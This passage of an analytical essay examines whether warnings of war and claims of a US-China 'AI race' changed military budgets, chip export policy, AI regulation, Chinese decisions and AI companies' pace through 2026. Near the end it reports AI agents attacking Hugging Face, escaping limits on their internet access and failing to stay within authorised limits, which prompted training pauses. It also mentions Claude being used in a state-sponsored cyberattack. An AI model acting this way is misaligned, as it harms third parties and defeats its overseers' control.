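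| Year | United States ($ billion) | Change | China's announced growth | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 738 | | 6.6% | |
| 2021 | 740 | 0% | 6.8% | Davidson's testimony, March |
| 2022 | 778 | 5% | 7.1% | Russia invades Ukraine, February |
| 2023 | 858 | 10% | 7.2% | Minihan's memo leaks, January |
| 2024 | 886 | 3% | 7.2% | |
| 2025 | 895 | 1% | 7.2% | The year Minihan expected a war |

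The American military budget grew faster after Davidson spoke. President Biden had asked for $753 billion for 2022, and Congress added about $25 billion. The testimony most likely had its effect, if any, on that addition. But even if Davidson's warning had been the only reason for it, which is hard to believe, the effect would have been about 3 percent of the budget.

The 10 percent rise for 2023 is a much worse candidate. Congress passed it in December 2022, before Minihan's memo leaked but after Russia had invaded Ukraine, and in a year when American prices rose by about 8 percent. Military budget growth slowed sharply in the two years after the leak because Congress and the president had agreed in June 2023 to limit spending in return for raising the government's debt ceiling. Congress kept to the agreed defence totals in both years.

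Congress was more generous towards a war already under way. According to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that compiles the standard figures on military spending, Congress gave the Defense Department $127 billion in extra money for Ukraine between 2022 and 2025. When Congress approved no new money of this kind in 2025, the year in which Minihan had expected a war with China, American military spending fell by 7.5 percent after inflation, to $954 billion.

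The fall is unlikely to last. Newswav's *Global military spending hits US$2.89 trillion* reports that Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026, and that the total could reach $1.5 trillion in 2027 if Congress accepts President Trump's proposal. An increase of that size would break from the earlier trend. Davidson's warning might have contributed, since the larger effects in Richardson's equations also took a long time to appear. But he testified five years before the 2026 budget, and the war in Europe and change of president in between could also explain the increase.

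### China's replies and China's budget

Well before either American spoke, Xi Jinping was denying that war was inevitable. In a speech in Seattle in September 2015, he said there was "no such thing as the so-called Thucydides trap". He added that major countries might create such traps for themselves if they repeatedly misjudged each other, an idea close to Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. He told Biden in November 2024 that the trap was not a historical inevitability, and repeated this to Trump in 2026.

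In March 2023 Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, said there would surely be "conflict and confrontation" if the United States did not change course. The prediction was conditional, but much harsher than Xi's usual language. Two days earlier China had announced a 7.2 percent increase in its military budget, compared with 7.1 percent the year before.

China's military budget hardly changed in response to any of these statements. Its announced growth rate rose gradually from 6.6 percent in 2020 to 7.2 percent in 2023 and then stayed there. The rate did not jump after Davidson's testimony or Minihan's memo, or fall when Xi rejected the idea of the trap. By SIPRI's estimate, which includes spending outside the official budget, China spent 62 percent more in 2025 than in 2016 after inflation, and the United States spent 11 percent more.

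SIPRI reports that China's military spending rose 7.4 percent after inflation in 2025, the largest rise in a decade. The average annual rise over the previous eight years, calculated from SIPRI's figures, was about 5.3 percent. The apparent acceleration may partly reflect low inflation. The official budget grew no faster than in 2024, but Chinese consumer prices were almost flat in 2025, so the same increase in yuan probably bought more.

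SIPRI puts China's military spending at 1.7 percent of GDP in 2025, the same as its average from 2016 to 2024. The simplest explanation is that China's leaders let the military budget grow with the economy. American talk about Taiwan could still have led them to shift money from soldiers to missiles without affecting the total.

Taiwan's spending changed more, rising by 14 percent in 2025 after average growth of about 4 percent a year over the previous eight years. This was the largest yearly increase since at least 1988. SIPRI connects it with larger and more complex Chinese military exercises around the island. Taiwan's government also promised to aim for 5 percent of GDP by 2030, after Trump had called for 10 percent. The exercises and Trump's call are more direct explanations than an American admiral's 2021 warning.

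### European warnings of war with Russia

Military spending in Europe did abruptly start growing faster, but this began before the best-known warnings of war with Russia. On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a €100 billion fund for the German armed forces. German military spending has grown by more than 10 percent each year since 2023, according to SIPRI. Boris Pistorius, the defence minister, began to say only in 2024 that Germany had to be ready for war by 2029. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said in June 2025 that Russia could be ready to attack the alliance within five years.

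Later that month, NATO members agreed to spend 5 percent of GDP by 2035, with 3.5 percent for core military needs and up to 1.5 percent for related purposes such as infrastructure. European military spending rose by 14 percent in 2025, to $864 billion. The pledge can't have caused much of that rise, because governments had already set most of their budgets for the year.

SIPRI's figures for individual countries don't suggest that fear of Russia alone determined who spent more in 2025.

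| Country | Change in 2025, after inflation | Change, 2016–25 | Share of GDP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | +59% | +154% | 2.0% |
| Spain | +50% | +122% | 2.1% |
| Germany | +24% | +118% | 2.3% |
| Poland | +23% | +207% | 4.5% |
| Finland | +17% | +87% | 2.6% |
| France | +1.5% | +21% | 2.0% |
| United Kingdom | −2.0% | +32% | 2.4% |

Military spending grew much faster in 2025 in Belgium and Spain, which are far from Russia, than in Poland or Finland, which border it. Belgium and Spain had been well below NATO's older target of 2 percent of GDP, and both ended the year at or just above it. Spain's government had resisted NATO's new target, saying that 2.1 percent was enough. Pressure from allies, especially from Trump, explains this pattern better than a sudden fear of invasion. Over the decade, Poland's spending rose much more than Spain's, as one would expect if danger mattered more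 in the long run.

Warnings could still have made the increases easier to approve. In March 2025 German legislators exempted military spending above 1 percent of GDP from the constitutional limit on government borrowing. Voters who had heard for a year that Russia might attack by 2029 may have accepted the extra debt more readily. Germany now plans to reach 3.5 percent of GDP by 2029, the year in Pistorius's warning. But its ordinary five-year financial plan also ends in 2029, so the matching date is weak evidence that the warning influenced the target. The vote also came weeks after Trump had publicly quarrelled with Ukraine's president and made Europeans doubt American protection.

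Russia's military spending is also a poor test of how it reacts to European statements, because Russia was paying for a war in Ukraine regardless of what Rutte said about the future. Its spending rose by 5.9 percent in 2025, the slowest growth since the full-scale invasion.

Spending figures for the next few years may be harder to interpret. A SIPRI researcher quoted in European Pravda's *SIPRI* (2026) warns that governments trying to meet the NATO targets may blur the line between military spending and other security spending. A country could then report a large increase after the warnings and the pledge but buy few additional weapons.

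## What claims of an AI race did to American policy

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American contractors, technology companies and officials were soon saying that the United States was in a race with China and had to win it. The effects of these claims should be easier to trace than those of an admiral's warning about Taiwan, because most of the speakers wanted something specific, such as money for military AI, lighter rules for AI companies or limits on the chips China could buy.

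### Who made the claim, and to whom

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Claim | What the speaker stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | US intelligence officials | China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| April 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | The Senate | Limits on technology such as facial recognition would put America behind China | Lighter regulation after a privacy scandal |
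| 2019 | Mark Esper, defense secretary | Technology companies | China's ambitions made their help necessary | Civilian software and engineers for the military |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | Congress and the president | The United States was not ready for China's progress | More public money for AI, including for commercial suppliers |
| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI | President Trump, through a newspaper advertisement | "America Must Win the AI War" | Military contracts and favourable policy |
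| March 2025 | OpenAI | The White House | China's Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030 | Relief from state laws and copyright limits |
| July 2025 | The White House | Federal agencies and the public | America was in a race for global dominance in AI | Support for deregulation and new data centres |

Most of these examples come from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by a journalist who also co-wrote a research paper on the subject. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. One official who heard Altman's warning about AGI later concluded that the warning was just a sales pitch.

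*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the notes Zuckerberg brought to the hearing, in which the planned answer to any question about breaking up Facebook was that it would strengthen Chinese companies. He had therefore prepared the China argument as a defence, though he may also have believed it.

A financial interest is generally weak evidence of insincerity in this field. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a reason to promote the race, but he would also have had a good reason to start the fund if he believed every word of the essay. Mulliner, the gun maker of the 1909 naval scare, was hoping for orders, but he was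 right about Krupp's expansion.

Critics of race claims have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that works on catastrophic risks and has supported some of the think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's policy towards China.

### Money for the Pentagon

The Pentagon asked for roughly $800 million for AI in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024. Over the same period, Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell software to the military, lobbied for a larger AI budget to counter China. Alexandr Wang, then Scale AI's chief executive, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. American companies were far ahead in private investment, so he may have been counting only government money.

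Both companies won large contracts, but the timing doesn't always fit the idea that talk of a race brought in the money. Scale's $249 million agreement dates from 2022, before Wang testified in July 2023.

The Commission's report is a better test because it included a specific spending target. The Commission, which Congress had set up and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. Starting from $800 million, that would have meant about $4 billion. Three years after the report, the Pentagon was requesting less than half that amount, or about a fifth of one percent of the national defence budget. If the race claim raised these requests, it raised them by much less than the Commission recommended.

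The request for 2027 is much larger. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, asks for $46 billion for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, meaning computing centres that the government mostly owns. It also asks for $2.9 billion for other AI projects and $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, puts AI and joint command and control together at $58.5 billion and describes the $46 billion as a multi-year effort. These categories are probably wider than those behind the earlier figures, so the apparent 25-fold growth in the AI budget since 2024 is probably overstated. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) gives only $29.5 billion for what seems to be the same initiative.

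Still, the change was abrupt, since the infrastructure programme had no procurement money in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. The race claim is one possible cause. A Pentagon official told reporters that the initiative was in line with the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race. The clearest case of an official giving the race as his reason in the order itself came in January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes him as saying that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins", and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend.

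The budget document gives more ordinary reasons. The Pentagon had been buying computer chips in small, disconnected batches, which its officials considered wasteful. They justify the drone money with "lessons learned from recent conflicts". In the pages on AI and drones, they write about staying ahead of adversaries but never name China. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, did name China when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2026, and he accused Chinese developers of copying American models. But he also cited the war with Iran, which had shown a need for machines that could find mines in the Strait of Hormuz (The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*).

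The administration had also softened its language about China before it made this request. The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 called for deterring China "through strength, not confrontation", and gave more attention to migration and drugs. A month later the Pentagon told Congress how it would spend $12.6 billion to counter China's military build-up in Asia, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Pentagon spends $12.6 billion to upgrade surveillance of China's subs, satellites*. Continued spending after the language softened fits the threat and pretext accounts better than the prophecy account, although a few months of milder language is a short test.

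### What Congress did with the request

The Pentagon put the $46 billion for AI centres into a $350 billion package that Republicans would have to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Officials say reconciliation suits large one-time investments. It also meant they didn't have to give up anything in the regular $1.1 trillion budget to pay for the centres, so the request is weak evidence of how urgent they thought the race was.

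Congress had not approved the package by mid-November 2026. The House passed a budget resolution that allowed $60 billion instead of $350 billion, mainly for munitions and the costs of current fighting, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). House appropriators called the Pentagon's method "risky and uncoordinated" (MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*). Trump renewed his call for the full amount on 12 November, but *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) describes it as a long shot.

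Senators moved nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* highlights munitions, missile defence, fighter aircraft and ships. The Pentagon had wanted to raise its autonomous warfare group's budget from $225 million to about $55 billion, but the group would get an extra $3 billion. The committee gives its reasons in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, which names China first among America's adversaries, then says that the fighting of 2026 had exposed how few munitions the country had. As in the study by Caldara and colleagues, actual war seems to have raised spending more than the threat of war.

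Even presidential orders have brought little money. In June 2026 Trump signed two directives telling the government and the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. Later that month the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds, but none of it was dedicated to the software the directives required. Lackey (2026), who acknowledges that his firm sells such software to the military, complains about this omission in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*.

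Private companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI, seven times the Pentagon's AI request for 2024. Companies expect customers to pay for AI, and they compete with one another at least as directly as with Chinese firms, so they would probably have built most of these data centres even if nobody had mentioned China. Race claims may have had more effect on what companies are willing to sell to the military. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, and its executives said that democracies should lead in a global competition. Dropping the pledge would also have given Google access to military contracts, and we can't tell from the announcement alone which reason came first.

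### Chip exports

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Unlike a larger budget, this policy slows the rival down without adding to America's own arsenal. The influence of race thinking is more visible in this decision than in any other.

The Commission had recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment a year and a half earlier. Several people connected with that work then entered government, including Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and former commissioner Jason Matheny, who all went to the White House. Transformer cites *Wired* reporting that traces the main work on the controls to a small group who had overlapped at a Georgetown University research centre and the White House science office. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in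 the most important chips was no longer enough, and that America needed as large a lead as possible. Reporters who spoke privately with Biden's senior officials wrote in January 2025 that every conversation had come back to China.

The controls also cost American companies sales. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has called the controls misguided. Because they hurt a powerful industry, they are harder to explain as a pretext than a tax break or subsidy would be. However, Anthropic and other AI developers that favoured the controls stood to gain from weaker Chinese competitors.

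So the belief in a race probably changed this decision, but it is less clear that the public claim did. The Commission's report matters as evidence mostly because people who shared its views later held office, and they would have held those views even if the report had stayed secret. The government had also restricted chip sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 and 2020, before the Commission finished its work. Officials justified the controls by citing China's weapons programmes, a danger they could have learned about from intelligence reports.

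Trump's export policy is evidence that a race claim doesn't dictate any particular policy. His officials kept saying that America had to win but drew the opposite conclusion about exports from the one Biden's officials had drawn. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology, and that Chinese AI running on American chips was better than China learning to make its own. In May 2025 the Commerce Department cancelled a Biden-era rule on AI exports shortly before it took effect. If the same claim can justify both selling chips and withholding them, other beliefs must largely determine which one a government chooses. One is a belief about how close AGI is. Many of Biden's advisers thought it might be close, while Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction.

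### Rules for AI companies

Abiri uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He thinks it rests on three assumptions:

- a country that moves faster gets a lead that lasts;
- rules slow companies down considerably;
- the lead is worth more to national security than the protection the rules would have given.

He disputes all three. On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. On the second, he argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, although much of his evidence comes from environmental regulation. On the third, he warns that unregulated AI could help hostile groups make biological weapons or spread disinformation.

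The first point needs a qualification, because a small gap in test scores can hide a larger one in time or money. Michael told the Senate that America was six to twelve months ahead and had recently gained a few months. But if Abiri is right, the race argument for deregulation is a bad one. That doesn't settle whether it influenced legislators and presidents, who can act on bad arguments or ignore good ones.

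California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The state legislature passed it anyway in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes, and he did not mention China. He may have had unstated reasons, including the wishes of an industry based in his state, but those would have existed without a foreign rival.

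On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required companies to report safety test results. His party had promised this in its July 2024 platform, saying the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled some of the best American ones. Sacks then said that R1 proved Trump right to revoke the order. R1's release can't have been the reason for the revocation, because Trump had decided on it months earlier. The race claim mostly served to defend a decision made for other reasons.

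Claims of an AI race failed in their most direct test. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. A trade association leader called the ban important in the race against China, and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Many senators had other worries, such as states' rights and children's safety online, and the race claims weren't strong enough to outweigh them.

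Newsom signed a different AI safety law, SB 53, in September 2025. It makes developers of the most powerful models publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither the governor nor the talk of a race had changed since he vetoed SB 1047, so the contents of the bill must have mattered more than that talk. The campaign against SB 1047 may still have influenced SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure and is easier for companies to accept.

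The voluntary accord of September 2026 is weaker counter-evidence, because a company that wanted to use the race to avoid binding law could still sign it. According to the Associated Press, Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the agreement in court. OpenAI had asked for something similar in March 2025, when it proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government and complained about a patchwork of state rules.

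### Were the warnings right?

Some claims about Chinese competition in AI were accurate, unlike the Cold War claims of a missile gap. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence said in 2021 that China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans, and DeepSeek's R1 later showed that Chinese developers could come close to the best American models with fewer advanced chips.

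In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States should develop AI as fast as possible and deny China the chips and tools it needs. They think the two countries are competing in AI because they want incompatible world orders. They argue that China would sign an AI treaty and then cheat, while American courts would enforce it at home. Inspectors could not verify such a treaty, they say, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack.

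On this view, race talk is a symptom of the rivalry, as in the threat account. Dodge and Hochberg find the administration's language too mild, noting that the Action Plan mentions China only twice. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote their section on the state of AI. One of the main examples in that section counts against their conclusion. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and broke into roughly four. China was hostile in this case, but the attackers were using an American product, so if the American company had moved faster, it would have given them a better tool unless it also kept them out.

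Other evidence suggests that many race claims misdescribe China's aims. Its national plan for spreading AI through the economy doesn't mention AGI. The latest five-year plan says only that the country will explore ways to develop it, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power in one large project, according to Transformer. The heads of several Chinese companies want to build AGI, but they have much less money than their American rivals. China is a serious competitor in AI, but there is little sign of the state-run sprint to AGI that Altman described in 2017.

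Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that there is no race worth running, because military AI has no finish line short of conquering or permanently disabling the rival. Leads also disappear quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It kept its methods secret, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

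AI competition could still be an arms race without a finish line, since the Anglo-German naval race had none either. The argument about copying is stronger, but it applies mainly to software. Arbel and Tokson accept that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines, and Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that half of the West's advantage in such bottlenecks could last five to ten years. If both are right, a government that wants to stay ahead has a better case for controlling exports of machines than for freeing its AI companies from safety rules.

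Arbel and Tokson also suspect that talk of a race may create one, as in the prophecy account. The American record supports only part of this. Claims of a race probably contributed to the export controls and gave the Pentagon a reason to request far more money for 2027, but Congress has not provided that money, and the largest investments were commercial. The rest of the argument depends on whether anyone in Beijing, or in a rival laboratory, sped up because of what Americans said.

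## Whether China and rival AI companies raced in response

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, publicly recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. If American talk of a race easily provoked China, this recommendation should have prompted a response. As far as outsiders can tell, the Chinese government has not started a comparable programme since. But the recommendation was not binding, and Chinese leaders may have been waiting to see whether Congress would fund the programme.

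### The argument that American talk creates a Chinese race

As early as 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it makes cooperation harder and could encourage an actual race.

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, explains how American AI companies' claims could provoke China. To win government support, the companies tell Washington that whoever leads in AI will gain a decisive and perhaps irreversible advantage. Chinese leaders can hear this too. If they believe it, they have a reason to catch up or, if they think they can't, to stop everyone, for example by disrupting the production of advanced chips in Taiwan. Americans then treat whatever China does as proof that the companies' claims were right.

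In this version, the rival infers from the claim how much winning is worth. A Chinese official could dismiss every American speech as lobbying and still worry that the speakers were right about the technology.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the "dominance doctrine", the most extreme belief about what winning is worth. Its proponents expect AI systems to take over most AI research, so that even a small lead keeps growing. They think the leader will use these systems to design weapons and defences that make its rivals' nuclear deterrents useless, and can then force everyone else to stop. Someone who believes this has little reason to accept second place, and much more reason to hurry than someone who thinks rivals can copy any advance within months.

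In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) fear that American talk of a race could provoke China into racing for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh, who in his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". One of those actors is Graham Allison, who has placed AI at the forefront of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen".

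Their evidence that China isn't racing is mostly an absence of signs that it is. They see less secrecy and looser controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders don't publicly talk of beating America to superintelligence. So even on their account, the prediction of a race has not yet caused one.

### What China did, and what came first

China's main decisions on AI and chips can be set beside what Americans had recently said and done.

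| Date | Chinese decision | Recent American talk | Recent foreign actions or products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | First state chip fund, about 139 billion yuan | Little about an AI race | China imports most of its advanced chips |
| July 2017 | Plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Little in public about racing China | Google's AlphaGo beats the best human Go players |
| 2019 | Second chip fund, about 204 billion yuan | Executives and officials start to cite Chinese AI | US restrictions on the Chinese firms ZTE and Huawei |
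| July 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium | An official commission warns that China is catching up | US chip controls of October 2022 |
| May 2024 | Third chip fund, 344 billion yuan | Race claims are common | US tightens the controls in October 2023 |
| August 2025 | Detailed targets for the "AI+" initiative | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | DeepSeek's success with fewer advanced chips |

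American claims of an AI race can't explain China's 2017 AI plan, because most of them came later and cited the plan as evidence. The State Council called AI a new focus of international competition in the plan, so the idea of a contest did not come only from Americans. But the plan set targets for research and industry, not for a weapon or superintelligence.

China's AI+ initiative, a plan to spread AI through the economy, doesn't seem to have begun as a response to the American Action Plan. China's premier announced the initiative in March 2024, before the American plan, though the government published its targets a month after that plan. The government wants AI agents and smart devices to be in use across more than 70 percent of their potential market by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The 2026 five-year plan, which mentions exploring AGI only vaguely, doesn't seem to be a response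 to American claims either.

China's chip funds are better evidence of a reaction to American policy. The second fund was 47 percent larger than the first. The third, which came after Washington restricted chip exports, was worth $47.5 billion, 69 percent more than the second. But China started the first fund years before the controls because it already depended on foreign chips, so the controls can explain only part of this spending.

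Werner says China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used to make chips, and supported its own chipmakers in retaliation for US export controls. This weakens her evidence for the effect of talking about a race, because China would have had the same reason to retaliate if no American company had mentioned one.

Chinese company heads have also complained more about chips than about speeches. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Alibaba's chief executive has made AGI his company's main goal, according to a news report that Amadori and colleagues cite. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan, or about $52 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years. This was a month after DeepSeek released R1, so Alibaba may have been responding to a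 Chinese competitor as much as to an American one. The investment was also modest by American standards, averaging about $17 billion a year when Amazon alone planned to invest about $100 billion in 2025.

In early 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters known to the research group Epoch AI, and China had about 15 percent. American export controls are meant to keep Chinese computing capacity low, so this gap doesn't show that China has chosen not to race.

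### Reactions to speeches and to export controls

Diplomatic meetings give some direct evidence of what bothers Chinese officials. In 2024 a large American delegation went to Switzerland to discuss the dangers of AI with them. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Even so, the two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

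The United States later eased some of the controls by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under licence. If the controls alone had been driving China's effort to make its own chips, Chinese companies should have gone back to buying American ones. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that there had been a "paucity" of orders because China was developing competing chips. He was defending the sales policy, so he had a reason to play down demand. But China's effort does seem to have continued after the United States eased the strictest controls, perhaps because Chinese buyers expected it to tighten them again.

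On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Talk of an AI race had not provoked such a threat. In mid-September Trump had written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and less than two weeks later Xi visited Washington and agreed to a dialogue on AI.

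The record is therefore consistent with China responding to American restrictions and paying little attention to American talk of a race. Race claims could still have affected China indirectly if they helped bring about the export controls, which gave China another reason to build its own chip industry.

### Could China be racing quietly?

A country that is behind has good reason not to announce that it wants to overtake the leader. Tirpitz kept his final goal vague, and Chinese leaders could be doing the same. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that they are judging what China says and does in public.

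Some signs of rivalry do not appear in official plans. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster so that they can act before an enemy does (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The White House has accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Beijing also blocked Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders.

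The low number of H200 orders is some evidence that China is not secretly racing. A government that thought the next two years would be decisive would probably buy every good chip it could get while building its own. However, official orders leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice Washington tried to stop in November.

China also has reasons to develop AI quickly that have nothing to do with what Americans say. It wants economic growth and doesn't want to depend on foreign suppliers. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). That belief alone could sustain a large programme.

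China's leadership has not published papers comparable to the British ones from 1909, so an American speech may have changed a decision without leaving a public record. So far, the public evidence only makes a large effect unlikely.

### When companies expect a rival to build it anyway

The clearest examples of people's belief in a race changing their decisions come from AI companies. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was "going to happen anyway", someone other than Google should do it first. They founded OpenAI with others that December, so the belief that a rival would build a dangerous technology helped to create another competitor.

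Believing that a rival will go ahead can lead even a company that cares only about safety to hurry. Suppose the company sees a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if it builds a powerful system quickly, a 20 percent risk if a careless rival builds one first, and a 2 percent risk if everyone waits. If r is the chance that the rival goes ahead while the company waits, the risk from waiting is 2 + 18r percent. Waiting is safer only if r is below about 44 percent. If someone persuades the company that r is 60 percent rather than 40 percent, building quickly will look safer than waiting.

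The argument for speeding up depends on the rival being more dangerous. If the rival's system would also carry a 10 percent risk, waiting is safer whenever there is any chance the rival will wait too. Two companies may each speed up because each thinks the other is more careless, but at most one of them can be right.

Rivals have also affected written safety policy. In its April 2025 rules for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A competitor's public statements alone would not meet that condition. Google also reacted to a competitor's release. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and hurried out a competing product.

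What companies say probably matters more when they are raising money. According to Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic told investors in a pitch that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards. An investor who believes this has to invest now or miss the chance. But the same pitch would attract money to every leading company, so it could speed up the whole industry even if no company reacted to a rival's words.

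### The appeals for a slower pace in 2026

In 2026 people inside these companies began to argue publicly for slowing down. In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and international cooperation. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called this a rare moment of agreement, although others were still pushing for acceleration.

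Trump was one of them. He said later that month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press.

If talk of a race makes companies speed up, appeals for restraint might make them slow down. Several pauses did follow such appeals, but most of those pauses also followed safety incidents.

| Pause or delay | Reported reason | What had happened before |
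|---|---|---|
| August: OpenAI stops some training of its latest models for two weeks | Its AI agents had attacked the platform Hugging Face | The July attack and the employees' letter |
| September: OpenAI pauses other training and testing of its most capable models | Agents had got around limits on their internet access | New incidents, and Amodei's essay |
| September: OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits | The same |
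| November to at least January: Anthropic delays training its next flagship model | It wanted better alignment and security first | Incidents at both companies, and Amodei's essay |

Axios reported the August pause, and the Associated Press and Reuters reported the two in September. OpenAI had strong reasons for all three even if nobody had written a letter or an essay, because its agents kept escaping its controls and it had to respond. The appeals may have made the September pauses easier, since Altman and his main competitor had both just said they wanted a slower pace.

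Anthropic's delay in training new models is the best candidate for a pause that followed an appeal. Amodei announced it on 30 November in a second essay (Lotz 2026, in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He said no safety incident had caused it, and that Anthropic now required a higher standard of safety before training its next generation of models. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the delay will last at least six weeks. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei admitted would make up for some of the lost time.

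The man who made the appeal also runs the company, so the delay shows that he was willing to act on his own words, but not that they changed what a rival did. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much more capable than people an AI system may become. Reports of their reply mention no matching delay in OpenAI's own training.

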